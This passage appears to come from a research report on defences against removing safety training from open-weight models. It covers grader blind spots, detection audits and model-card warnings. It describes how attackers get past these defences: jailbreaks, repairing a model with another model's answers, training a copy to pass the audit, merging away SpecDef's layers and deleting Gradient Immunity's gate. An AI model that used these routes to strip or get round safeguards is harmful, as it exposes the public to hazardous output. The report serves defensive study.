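Tests of answer quality can be just as misleading. Russinovich ran two public benchmarks on all eight models and scored the answers with StrongREJECT's automatic grader. In 14 of the 16 comparisons, the attacked models' scores with and without the defence differed by no more than 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Qwen3.5-27B on HarmBench's chemical and biological prompts, the score rose from 0.59 without the defence to 0.99 with it, partly because the attack on the undefended version had left more refusals in place. Someone relying on the grader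 alone would conclude that the defence made the model more dangerous, even though the share of answers with fatal flaws rose from 2% to 48%.

FORTRESS, the set of weapons-related requests written by experts, grades each answer against a list of points it should contain. Russinovich introduced errors into 24 top-scoring answers from attacked, undefended models, and none lost any credit. The rubric checks only whether a topic is present, so a wrong value gets the same credit as the right one.

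A low compliance score can still be useful for evaluating other defences. DDO tries to preserve refusals, and counting refusals is a fair test of that. But to test a defence that corrupts answers, graders need to check each critical detail against a reliable reference. Such references are expensive to produce and contain the information the defence is meant to protect, so few outside groups could run the test.

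### Warnings that attackers can read

No developer has yet released a model with Fool's Gold. Russinovich says a release would need a provenance signal (a mark that shows where a copy came from) and a notice in the model card (the document that describes a model to its users). The notice would warn that altered copies may confidently state falsehoods.

An honest user who reads the warning can avoid altered copies or check their answers. An attacker who reads it learns not to trust an abliterated copy. They can then use a jailbreak, which still gets the original answers, or repair the model with answers from another one. But attackers can't tell from the warning which answers are false, so one who has only the abliterated model is no better able to use it and may give up sooner.

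The warning may not reach the people who need it, because whoever uploads an altered copy can leave it out. Platforms could look for such copies with Hurtado's audit, using the defended release as the reference. The audit detected 53 of 57 abliterated models and wrongly flagged 14% of harmless edits. It fails if the uploader can choose the reference, since comparing the altered model with itself shows no change. Hurtado therefore recommends that publishers sign their checkpoints cryptographically. A determined uploader can also train a model to pass the audit, and one model that passed this way still gave unsafe answers to all 20 harmful test prompts.

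Keeping the defence secret would protect honest users even less, and the secret would be hard to keep. Anyone could discover the defence by asking an abliterated copy a few hazardous questions whose answers they already knew.

The defences in this report differ in how well they work once attackers know about them. Data filtering holds up best, because an attacker who knows which facts are missing still has to collect them. A hard hardware lock still works if its key is long and the attacker can't get the device. Fool's Gold still works against people who have no jailbreak and no outside source of answers. DDO's designers assumed from the start that attackers would know about it, but repeated estimation still recovered most of the compliance. SpecDef and Gradient Immunity do worst, because an attacker who knows how they work can merge SpecDef's extra layers and delete Gradient Immunity's gate.
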